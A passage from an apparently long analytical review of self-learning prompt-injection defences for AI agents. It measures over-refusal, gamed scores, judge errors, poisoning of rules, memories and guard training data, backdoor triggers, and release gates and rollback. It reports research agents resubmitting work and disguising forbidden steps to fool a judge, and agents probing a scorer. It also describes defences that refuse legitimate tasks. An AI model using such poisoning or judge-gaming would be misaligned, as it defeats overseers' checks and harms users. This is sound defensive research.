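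Learning also requires the defence to notice that an attack succeeded. Le and colleagues describe an SED judge that works without the benchmark's labels. But according to *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), the released version of SED's AgentDojo test uses the benchmark's own security checker to decide which runs to learn from. SED's rate of 0.42% on AgentDojo may therefore partly reflect access to a checker that a deployed agent would not have.

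A fair test of a learning defence would give the attacker the same resources as the defender. The attacker could read the current rules, use an equally capable model, make as many attempts as the defender, and keep attacking after the defender's last update. Each study in the table seems to fall short of this standard in some respect.

CoDeL comes close, because the attacker and defender both improve for ten rounds. But the experiment with a frozen defender started from almost the same success rate as the joint training, so it probably used the defender from before that training. Freezing the trained defender and letting the attacker continue for another ten rounds would be more informative.

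Evolution Under Fire used GPT-5 as both attacker and defender. The attacker studied the agent's behaviour, while the defender could also read the harness's code. The harness search also resumed after the attack search had ended, so the defender moved last. The defender also moved last in the case of GPT-Red, which had finished training before OpenAI used its injections to train GPT-5.6.

Other tests let the attacker act after the defence was fixed, but limited its knowledge or resources. HARD's attacker saw the agent's responses and a judge's feedback, but was not given the rules. PIPETTE's attacker relied on a small model and was not tailored to the defence. In the main test of the Gemini probes, the attacker rewrote each attack only once.

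SED was still learning during its adaptive tests, so the attacks and the defence could respond to each other. But AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are general jailbreaking methods that were not designed to exploit a growing collection of rules.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers knowledge and a large budget, but the 12 defences could not learn in response. LSA and MAGIC are a closer match because both trained their defenders against evolving attackers. Qi and colleagues still broke those defenders more than 90% of the time with an outside attacker.

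## Lost usefulness and gamed scores

A defence can fail even when nobody attacks it. It may block work that its users need, or score well without making the system more secure. In both cases the defence does what its score or training data rewarded, which was not quite what its makers wanted.

### Outside instructions that the agent needs

Suppose the user now asks the assistant to order tulips from the florist's website. The checkout page tells customers to log in, and the shop then emails them a code to enter. The assistant has to follow both instructions to finish the order, even though they come from outside content. A defence that made the assistant ignore all outside instructions would prevent the unwanted poem but also stop it from completing the order.

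AgentDojo seldom reveals this problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading outside content. For instance, a request to pay a particular bill already implies that the agent must read the file and then send the money. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan.

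All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning, and in each one the agent encounters at least one helpful outside instruction. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
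| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two prompts preserved usefulness but stopped few attacks. Most of the other defences stopped nearly all attacks but also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Tool Filter chooses the agent's tools at the start, so it often removes one that the agent later needs. Progent updates the agent's permissions as the task proceeds, but its errors accumulate until it has blocked almost every useful tool. Prompt Guard 2 does little harm until it detects an injection, but then it discards the whole tool result, including the information the user wanted.

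CaMeL's zero scores may have more than one cause. It turns the user's request into a fixed program, which works poorly for open-ended tasks. It also needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. Better policies might have raised its scores.

Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model with security training, did much better, completing 55.0% of tasks. Attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from, completed only 10.0% of tasks. Security training is unlikely to have made a model five times as capable, so the two models may have received their tools or instructions in different ways. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much usefulness was lost through security training.

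People designed all ten of these defences or the methods that trained them, so the loss of usefulness is not unique to machine design. AgentDyn's lead author, Hao Li, also led the work on PIGuard and DRIFT, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. The losses may be smaller in a real product, where an assistant could ask its user about a doubtful step. In the test, the agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking.

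A utility floor protects usefulness only on the kinds of task used to measure it. Evolution Under Fire measured its 80% floor on AgentDyn, so a harness that ignored all outside instructions would have failed. Many such harnesses would have passed the same floor on AgentDojo.

### Training that breaks the agent

Security training can remove abilities that an agent needs even before it reads anything suspicious. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested small models trained with three published methods, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The researchers included no real attacks but added phrases that resembled them to about 30% of tool results. Each agent had ten steps to finish.

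| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The first action comes before any tool result, so the added phrases cannot have caused these failures. The StruQ models mostly produced tool calls that the harness could not read, and the SecAlign models often refused. When a user asked for the quarterly report in a documents folder, the Llama version replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed file-access tools.

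The reason may be in SecAlign's training data. In an example from Li and Zhao, a user asks to see the contents of a file that includes a planted instruction to delete everything. The preferred answer declines to follow that instruction, but it doesn't show the user the contents either. A model trained on many such pairs can earn its reward by refusing any task that involves files.

Li and Zhao argue that early failures become complete ones because the harness treats a refusal as a temporary error and retries until the steps run out. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which in one case checked a bank balance correctly and then spent the remaining nine steps declining to make the transfer. But retrying usually worked for Llama-3 with StruQ, which failed on its first action in 77% of tasks but still finished 80% of them.

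The paper's abstract contrasts timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for undefended models, but the first figure is for Mistral and the second is for Llama-3. SecAlign raised timeouts from 49.5% to 99.0% on Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% on Llama-3. The completion figures in the last column of the table probably show how often an agent finished at all, whether or not its result was correct. Li and Zhao say that they count a task as complete only if the result is correct, but completions and timeouts add up to 100% for every model, which would mean that no agent ever finished with a wrong answer.

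These results are strong evidence against two training methods on small models, but they do not support the paper's broader claim that security training destroys an agent's competence. Meta SecAlign lost almost no competence, and PIPETTE's training slightly raised the share of ordinary tasks that its agent completed.

Li and Zhao also object that Meta SecAlign requires the developer to put untrusted text in a special "input" role. They call this circular because the developer would have to identify attacks in advance. The objection seems too strong for agents. A developer only needs to know that a text came from a tool, not whether it is malicious, and Li and Zhao themselves had no trouble giving every tool result that role. The agent then finished 89.7% of tasks. The objection is stronger when a user pastes an outsider's text into a request, because the harness cannot easily separate that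 text from the user's own.

### Words that set off a detector

A detector can make a similar mistake by learning the vocabulary of attacks instead of their purpose. Many injections tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, so a detector may treat the word "ignore" as a warning sign. It would then flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore an error message, a mistake researchers call over-defence.

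In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test of whether detectors mistake harmless prompts for attacks. They looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, then used a language model and three human reviewers to remove unsuitable ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words. The paper also introduced a detector, which the researchers renamed PIGuard for the published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

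| Detector | NotInject prompts passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta's first version) | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard, basic training | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| PIGuard, with added attack examples | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
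| PIGuard, final version | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare scores on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a poor baseline because every prompt in the set is harmless, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scores close to that but misses most attacks.

The last three rows show that machine-made training data can both cause and reduce over-defence. GPT-4o-mini wrote 435 extra examples in formats rare in the training data, such as emails and spreadsheets. They helped the detector catch more attacks but also made it more likely to flag harmless prompts with trigger words.

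To correct this, Li and Liu ran the detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included. Continuing the earlier training with them raised the NotInject score to only 68.1%.

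The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit. The same model wrote both the corrective sentences and the test prompts, and the paper refers to the same writing instructions for both. The detector was trained on prompts very similar to the test prompts, though not on the test prompts themselves.

Later tests in other settings gave mixed results. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared ten detectors on attacks hidden in emails and tables, and found that only PIGuard did well on both. It caught 96% of the email attacks with a precision of 0.79, meaning that 79% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. The test contained 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts, so the number of false alarms follows:

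0.96 × 11,250 = 10,800 attacks caught

10,800 / 0.79 − 10,800 ≈ 2,870 false alarms

That is about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that PIGuard is permissive enough for ordinary use.

Agents pose a further difficulty because they read the results of tool calls as well as typed requests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on harmless tool results from AgentDojo. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these results, enough to interrupt 59.8% of tasks. Protect AI's detector flagged 30.1%, compared with only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. A low false-alarm rate on everyday text is therefore little help in choosing a detector for an agent.

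Even a modest error rate adds up over a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of tool results, and a task produces seven results with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%

Some detectors largely avoid over-defence. Two others in that study, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, flagged fewer than 1% of the AgentDojo results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several newer guard models also correctly accept nearly all NotInject prompts, though one of them, Granite, wrongly flagged 10.6% of those with three trigger words. These models are general safety guards, so their results are not directly comparable with PIGuard's. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also found over-defence on harmless prompts from public collections, so the problem is not limited to machine-written test prompts.

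Trained agents show the same weakness. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), adding a single trigger token increased false refusals by up to 50%. Some models also rejected a harmless task up to 90% of the time when it came late in the prompt, where injections often appear, compared with less than 10% otherwise.

PIGuard's correction is one of several remedies that train a defence on harmless cases resembling attacks, as Membrane does with its harmless twins. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) generated attacks, and harmless prompts containing trigger words, for particular settings such as questions about films or shares. They report that training on both greatly reduced missed attacks and false alarms on their own datasets. PIGuard's record on tool results suggests that the harmless cases need to come from the setting where the detector will be used. For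 an agent, that means real tool results, including some with legitimate instructions such as a request to log in.

### Lower attack success without more security

An automated search can come to rely on such mistakes, because it keeps any change that improves the score. A defence can stop attacks without adding security by making the agent refuse everything, crash or run out of steps. In each case the agent doesn't carry out the attacker's instructions, so the failure looks like security in a simple count of successful attacks.

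CaMeL's result on AgentDyn shows how much the choice of score matters. It is the best defence in the table by attack success alone. EvoSafeHarness instead subtracts attack success from the rate of task completion under attack, and on that score CaMeL gets 0 points, while the undefended agent gets 17.7 (55.5 − 37.8). DRIFT gets 26.3 and Prompt Sandwiching gets 25.0, although fewer than 1% of attacks succeed against DRIFT and 31.2% succeed against Prompt Sandwiching. The combined score rules out CaMeL, but a company choosing between the other two defences still needs to see task completion and attack success separately.

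People who tune defences by hand can make the same mistake. An attack designer can exploit the reverse mistake, as AlphaEvolve did with jailbreaks that crashed the server. Counting a missing reply as a failure for whichever side caused it removes the incentive to cause one. The test also has to include tasks performed under attack, where GPT-5.5's defence in HARD did very badly.

A defence can also improve its score by learning to recognise the test. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained Prompt Guard 2 on injections hidden in texts from several sources. As the detector caught more of the attacks in Wikipedia articles, the share of harmless Wikipedia articles it flagged rose from zero to 47%. Its false alarm rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%. The detector had apparently learned to treat a Wikipedia article as a sign of an attack. PIGuard did the same, but a simple probe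 on a model with fixed weights did not.

Nobody intended this, and an average over all sources would have made it look much less serious. Researchers can expose such shortcuts by reporting false alarms separately for each source, or by testing a detector inside a working agent instead of on a list of texts. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard in front of the agent's tools and measures both attack success and completed tasks. In a search that writes code, a reviewer can look for the shortcut directly, as the reviewer in EvoSafeHarness does.

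### Errors that a judge can introduce

When a language model judges the runs, a candidate can improve its score by changing what the judge notices. Let A be the true attack success rate, m the share of successful attacks that the judge misses, and f the share of safe runs that it wrongly marks as harmful. Then

measured rate = A × (1 − m) + (1 − A) × f

Suppose 20% of attacks succeed, the judge misses 10% of the successful ones, and f is 2%. The measured rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 19.6%. Now suppose a new candidate makes the agent end every run by confidently stating that it refused all suspicious requests, and the judge believes this often enough to miss half of the successful attacks. The measured rate falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%, although just as many attacks succeed. If the judge's error rates were the same for every candidate, they would not change the ranking. A search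 can exploit the errors when they depend on what a candidate makes the agent write.

Judges can also disagree with themselves. Mozilla.ai ran FlowJudge, a small model trained to grade according to written criteria, three times on the same set of tool calls. Its overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but its verdicts on individual cases did. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

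κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. The three pairs of runs scored between 0.26 and 0.27. If each run had approved half of the cases, two runs with this score would agree on about 63% of them, compared with 50% for coin tosses. One correct tool call received 1, 2 and 1 out of 2 across the three runs. According to one explanation, the call met all the criteria but lost a point for missing details.

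FlowJudge was not built to grade tool calls, so stronger judges may be much more consistent. Membrane's reviewer, for example, made few errors that affected the final result. But an inconsistent judge is especially risky in a search, because a designer can keep trying. If a bad candidate has a 20% chance of approval each time, the chance of at least one approval in five independent attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

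Some of Anthropic's research agents tried this by resubmitting unchanged methods, and some disguised forbidden steps to please a judge. Such cheating was rare, but a search keeps its best results, so a false success can matter even if it is rare.

Capable agents may also take an interest in the scorer itself. OpenAI's agents did so in the cybersecurity evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing answers. These agents were not designing defences, so the finding does not show how often a designer would behave this way, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a designer will use its evaluator only to measure how well its defences work.

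Researchers can sometimes avoid the judge by checking the environment afterwards, as AgentDojo does. If the florist's email tells the assistant to write to everyone in the address book, ordinary code can check the sent folder for those messages, regardless of what the assistant says it did.

Environment checks, however, detect only the outcomes their author anticipated, and they cannot be used to determine whether a persuasive essay is harmful. They also give a perfect security score to an agent that does nothing, so they need a second check that the user's task was done. Researchers could test their value directly by running the same search twice, once with a judge and once with environment checks, and comparing the winning defences on attacks that neither search had used.

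### Reading what a search has produced

Human reviewers could catch many of these faults if they can understand what the search produces. A single rule is usually easy to read. SED's rule about developer-mode role play, for example, specifies when it applies and what the agent should do. Someone who knows the agent's work could spot a condition that is too broad, such as one that would block lawful tasks that include a suspicious-looking step.

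A large set of rules is harder to review because small errors can add up. If each of the 97 patterns in one of HARD's gates wrongly matched one legitimate call in a thousand, and no two matched the same call, together they would block 9.7% of legitimate calls. With written advice of the kind SED produces, two sensible rules can also give conflicting instructions for the same request. A set of 23 rules has 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs to compare.

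Reviewers can also read a rule without foreseeing its effect. HARD's pattern against stealing credentials, for example, failed because of a line break. Progent's permissions on AgentDyn became too restrictive through a long series of updates, so a reviewer who approved the initial policy would not have seen the problem. Rules therefore have to be tested as well as read. One useful test is to remove a rule and measure what changes. This test led EvoSafeHarness to discard a general safety policy.

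Evolved programs can be harder to follow than lists of rules. Comments such as AlphaEvolve's on "Holographic Attention" would not help a reader understand what the code did, and readers of the Evolution Under Fire paper have no winning harness to examine. Fixed formats such as SHE's make review easier but restrict what the search can produce.

The evidence that human review works is mostly indirect. The reviewer that improved EvoSafeHarness's results was a language model, and so were the monitors that checked Anthropic's research agents. Their success shows that faults can be visible in the code, but people may be slower or less thorough. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in evolved harnesses and in hand-written ones of similar length, then counting how many security engineers find in each.

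Hand-made defences can be as hard to inspect as machine-designed ones. People designed the training methods for SecAlign and PIGuard, but nobody can read the weights of either model and find the rule that makes it refuse. Testing PIGuard's vocabulary one token at a time revealed some of its biases, but would miss any that depend on a combination of words. The author of a hand-written program can at least explain why a check is there. With an evolved program, a reviewer may have only the designer model's explanation, and would need to test whether the code matches it.

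## Tampering with the design loop and the limits placed on it

A defence that learns from attacks learns partly from material that attackers choose. When the florist's email gets past SED, it becomes part of the record SED uses to write its next rule. An attacker who knows this can send an attack mainly to influence the defence, a tactic security researchers call poisoning.

A poisoner may want to open a gap for a later attack or make the defence so strict that it blocks legitimate users. The evidence is stronger for some aims and entry points than for others.

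| Point of entry | Opening a gap | Blocking legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | Tried on SED without success | Demonstrated on SED |
| Stored rules | Hardly any effect on Membrane | Demonstrated on Membrane |
| Training data | Demonstrated on guard models | Demonstrated on guard models |
| The judge | Demonstrated on judges alone, only argued for learning defences | Only argued |

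### Recorded failures and stored rules

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* tested what SED learns from a single successful injection. Planted text in a simulated Slack workspace led an agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED's judge correctly marked the run as harmful, but the rule SED then wrote was too broad. It treated membership changes themselves as suspect, when it should only have stopped the agent from changing a channel's membership because outside text asked for it.

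The agent then refused many of the user's own requests to add or invite people. It completed 18 of 50 such tasks (36%), compared with all 50 when SED had learned from an ordinary attack instead. The 50 results come from five tasks repeated ten times, and the agent refused at least one task in every repetition. In a second batch it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agent still completed every unrelated task and blocked all 60 later injections, so a company that monitored only successful attacks would see nothing wrong.

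One poisoned run was enough to put the rule in memory, and further poisoned runs did not broaden it. The rule stayed there during later legitimate work, although its effect weakened.

The attack can poison SED only if it first works on the agent. The effect was weaker on the larger gpt-oss-120b than on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model used in the main experiment. Three other models, including Kimi K3, resisted the injections, so SED had nothing to learn from. But an agent that resists every injection could still acquire bad rules, because SED's judge sometimes misclassified legitimate work as harmful, as it had in the AgentHarm tests.

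The researchers also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, such as getting their own text into a rule or burying a useful rule under many others, but all five failed. A more determined attacker might do better, but refusals are easier to provoke than gaps in the defence. A plausible reason is that SED learns only from runs that its judge marks as harmful, so its lessons nearly always add restrictions.

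Membrane showed the same pattern when Choi and colleagues fed it false lessons through its normal learning process. When 20% of the lessons were false, the share of harmful requests admitted rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while mistaken refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. Membrane seldom retrieved the poisoned entries, and its relevance check discarded over a third of those it did retrieve. An attacker who could write directly into the memory raised mistaken refusals to 32.1%, but ordinary access controls should prevent this.

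Attackers have gained more from poisoning the memories of agents that do ordinary work. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single injection can give an attacker lasting control of such an agent. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes a similar danger in agents that save successful runs and imitate them later. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that save and retrieve memories more freely do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

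Le and colleagues cite the first two of these studies as a warning about unrestricted memory. The results do not apply directly to SED, because the memories in those studies guide an agent's work, while SED's rules mostly specify what the agent should refuse. However, SED puts its rules in the system prompt, so if an attacker got an instruction into a rule, the agent would receive it with the developer's authority.

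### Poisoned training data

Guard models can also learn from recorded attacks. In Rapid Response, a 2024 procedure, a language model writes variants of each new jailbreak that gets past the guard, and the developer trains the guard on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the procedure in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections from 2025. The paper shows that text hidden in a recorded jailbreak can hijack the model that writes the variants and make it produce training examples the attacker chooses.

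The researchers poisoned 18 of 900 recorded jailbreaks. Since the 900 recordings produced 3,000 variants, the poison made up about

18 × 3,000 / 900 = 60

of the 6,000 training examples, or 1%. The other half of the training set consisted of ordinary requests, which the attacker could not change. The guard was Llama Guard 4.

| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Block multiple-choice questions | 100% flagged |
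| Block questions on professional law | 98% flagged |
| Block requests that mention ChatGPT | At least 95% flagged |
| Admit harmful requests that mention a chosen harmless topic | 87% and 96% missed, for two topics |

Unpoisoned guards flagged almost none of the questions in the first two rows. The third result suggests that a florist might use such an attack to make a guard reject every message that names a rival shop. The last result is a backdoor, a weakness that only a particular trigger activates. It is the clearest demonstration that an attacker can use a defence's learning process to open a gap in it.

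Huang and colleagues tested a reconstruction of Rapid Response, and Anthropic's own system may have checks that would stop the attack. They also tried two remedies. The first was a language model that screened recordings before use. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones, so about two of the 18 would get through, and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second was to write the variants with Meta SecAlign, the model with security training. This worked better, cutting false alarms on law questions from 98% to zero. But the hidden text was fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign with adaptive attacks.

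In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the success of backdoors planted during safety training depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly on their share of the data. A small percentage of poisoned data is therefore not reassuring in itself, and having ten times as much clean data would not make a company ten times safer.

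The poison can also enter through the environment where a developer collects examples. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a strong agent encountered injections during runs that were recorded to train a smaller one. The smaller agent learned the backdoor but did better at ordinary tasks than one trained on clean data, so a developer comparing the two on usefulness would have chosen the compromised version. The study concerned ordinary agents, but a defence trained on an agent's runs could face the same problem.

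### False alarms without poisoning

An attacker can also provoke false alarms in a guard that does not learn. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that adding about 30 characters of text made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of a user's legitimate requests. For this result, the attacker needed a copy of the guard's weights and some way to alter the template that wraps each request, such as a software vulnerability. An attacker without the weights could get between 51% and 87% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 3 and less than 16% on GPT-4o.

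An attacker who can alter every request could do harm in many other ways, so this attack may not be the most attractive. It could do more damage, though, if the defence recorded the blocked requests as attacks and trained on them, because the false alarms could then continue after the company had repaired the template. Zhang and colleagues did not study defences that learn, so this is untested.

### The judge

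The judge's verdicts determine what SED learns. If an attacker got the judge to label a successful attack harmless, SED would store nothing, and the attack could work again. SED might also write a rule against legitimate work if the attacker got a harmless run labelled harmful.

Added text can mislead judges. *Style Over Substance* (2026) added readable sentences around each reply and left the reply itself unchanged, so the safety verdicts that flipped must have been errors. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), short additions made judges approve wrong answers more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 test conditions. Further training on such cases reduced one judge's rate of false approvals to 10%. These judges assessed whether answers were correct, so the rates may not apply to judgements about harm. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), also lists attacks that corrupt a judge during its training.

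Misleading a judge is only the first step in poisoning a defence. One of the five failed attacks on SED used forged evidence to fool its judge, so the complete attack has not yet worked against SED.

### The limits in Evolution Under Fire

Builders can limit what a designer may change and what its candidates may do. Evolution Under Fire, Wang and colleagues' search that grows a tree of harnesses, has unusually detailed rules of this kind. A fixed program, the controller, runs the tests and keeps the records. The diagnoser and expander, the two GPT-5 agents that design each new version, can't change the controller.

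| Rule | Threat it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The designer may edit only the candidate, not the benchmark, scorer or records | Falsified results | Candidates that fit the benchmark too closely |
| Candidates run without a network or credentials, and the controller carries out their tool calls | Leaks and damage during the search | Harm that appears only after release |
| Each task allows 16 model calls | Better scores bought with extra computing | Inefficient designs within the limit |
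| Candidates may not contain links to outside files, and the controller seals them before testing | Reaching other files or changing the code during a test | Harmful code in the permitted files |
| The diagnoser treats text from transcripts as untrusted | Instructions planted for the designer | A diagnoser that follows them anyway |
| Source checks reject benchmark names and copied attack text | Memorised answers | The same shortcut in other words |

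Ordinary code and operating-system restrictions enforce the first four rules, so no wording in an email can bypass them. The rule about untrusted text is weaker because it relies on a language model to tell data from instructions, and difficulty with that distinction is what makes prompt injection possible in the first place. Wang and colleagues reduce the possible damage by giving the diagnoser read-only access and removing anything that looks like a password from the records. Even so, a hijacked diagnoser could still give bad advice, and the expander might turn that advice into code.

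If the florist's email led the diagnoser to recommend an exception for messages from the florist's address, the new harness would score as well as before, since no benchmark email comes from that address. The source check would find no benchmark name or copied attack. Isolation would not help either, because the exception would do nothing until the harness was in use.

This risk was small in the experiments, where the attacks came from benchmarks or from GPT-5. It would be greater for a company that fed its customers' real email into the search. The danger is plausible, but none of the main experiments tested it by planting instructions for the diagnoser.

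The source check was automatic only in some runs. In earlier runs on AgentDyn, it came after the search. The controller also records every candidate's parent, code changes and results, which would help an investigator find when a suspicious exception first appeared.

### Tests before release

A release gate is a test that an update must pass before it protects real users. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes one in SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 conference talk about a guard that retrains on its own mistakes. A new version ships only if it still catches enough attacks and its false alarms stay within a budget. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a similar gate with two tolerances. In simplified notation, an update passes if

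R(new) ≥ R(reference) − r and F(new) ≤ F(reference) + f

R is the share of attacks caught, F is the share of legitimate requests blocked, and r and f are the tolerances. The test uses data not used in the update. If no candidate passes within a fixed budget, the automated loop stops and the developer has to retrain the underlying classifier.

If the gate allows each update to block one percentage point more legitimate requests than the last, ten updates could add ten points without failing it. Comparing every update with a fixed reference prevents this gradual increase.

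*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows why a gate needs both conditions. Over ten rounds of learning, a guard cut attack success from 19.6% to 8.2%, but the share of legitimate work it blocked rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. A gate with f set at two points would reject that update. The researchers also tested the guard from before and after learning with a stricter setting that blocked less serious warnings too. Attack success was then about 3% for both versions, and the share of legitimate work blocked was 14.6% before learning and 12.5% after. The same update would pass at that setting, so a company needs to test the setting it will use.

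An average can also hide a targeted attack. When Huang and colleagues poisoned a guard against questions formatted as HTML, it flagged 100% of them but less than 0.3% of questions in each of the other formats. If HTML made up 0.5% of a company's traffic, overall false alarms would be at most

0.005 × 100% + 0.995 × 0.3% ≈ 0.8%

A gate that allowed 1% would admit this guard. Testing each important category separately would expose the problem, but only if HTML were one of the categories. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) uses such a gate for document sorting. The classifier's owner lists the critical categories, and an update that does worse on any of them cannot go live.

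Backdoors are harder to catch because the guard behaves normally without the trigger. Huang and colleagues trained their guards to at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of each attack method. A gate that required 90% accuracy on the same examples would have admitted the backdoored guards.

SED's overly broad rules are easier to guard against. The researchers who poisoned SED also built a gate that checks each new rule before it is stored. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the attack, and the gate checks whether the rule would block them. It also checks whether the rule distinguishes the user's own requests from those in outside content. If a rule is too broad, SED gets two chances to narrow it, and the narrower version must still detect the original attack.

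In ten poisoned runs, 15 of the 25 proposed rules were already narrow enough. The gate narrowed nine others and failed to narrow one, which SED stored anyway because the rule still detected the attack. The gate reduced mistaken refusals substantially but did not eliminate them. Giving SED a harmless twin for the attack, as Membrane does, helped about as much as the gate overall, but a person had to choose the twin.

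*LiSA* (2026), which learns from users' reports of mistakes, is more cautious with broad rules. It requires enough evidence before applying one widely, and it writes narrower rules where reports in the same area conflict. This should reduce the effect of a single poisoned report, although an attacker might send several.

### Gradual release, rollback and approval

Tests can miss problems that real traffic would reveal. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a commercial guardrail whose developers run each new version beside the current one in a shadow deployment, where it classifies real requests but its decisions have no effect. Customers can then move to the new version gradually and return to the old one if needed. The developers mainly worry that an update might unexpectedly change what the guardrail blocks and disrupt customers' work.

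A survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), also recommends releasing an update to a small part of the traffic first and rolling it back automatically if it does badly. Rollback requires the developer to keep old versions of prompts, rules and memories as well as models. SED would make rollback difficult because it can merge a new rule with an old one or broaden their common parent, so deleting the bad rule might leave part of its effect in place.

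An experiment with robots shows why rollback alone may not be enough. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) deliberately introduced bad software updates. Performance did not measurably fall when updates were tested before release, but it dropped by an average of 14.5% when they were not. With rollback but no earlier test, the initial drop was about as large (17.6%), and in one group of runs the system never detected it. The test required 60 trial runs per update. For a language-model agent, some of the damage done before rollback might be permanent.

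Human approval can come at different points. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, when the system starts an update on its own, the update waits in a queue for review. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that updates a guard sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Here people are involved near the beginning. Security staff confirm that a new threat is real and take over if SESG can't deal with it. Otherwise, SESG generates the data, retrains the guard and releases it without further approval.

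Staff may notice poisoned examples when they confirm a threat, but they do not have to inspect what SESG generates from those examples. For a new style of jailbreak, SESG identifies the style and applies it to Sangfor's own stock of requests, which should limit the attacker's influence. For a new harmful subject, language models imitate the recorded examples directly. This method is closer to Rapid Response, so it may be more vulnerable to the same kind of poisoning.

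Anthropic's advice on updates is mainly about testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its January 2026 classifiers, warns that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks may overfit to a small set of cases. It also reports that bugs in the surrounding software created effective jailbreaks, so developers need to test the whole system, not just the classifier. Le and colleagues are more explicit about the role of people, writing that SED is no substitute for human oversight when the stakes are high.

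### Speed against review

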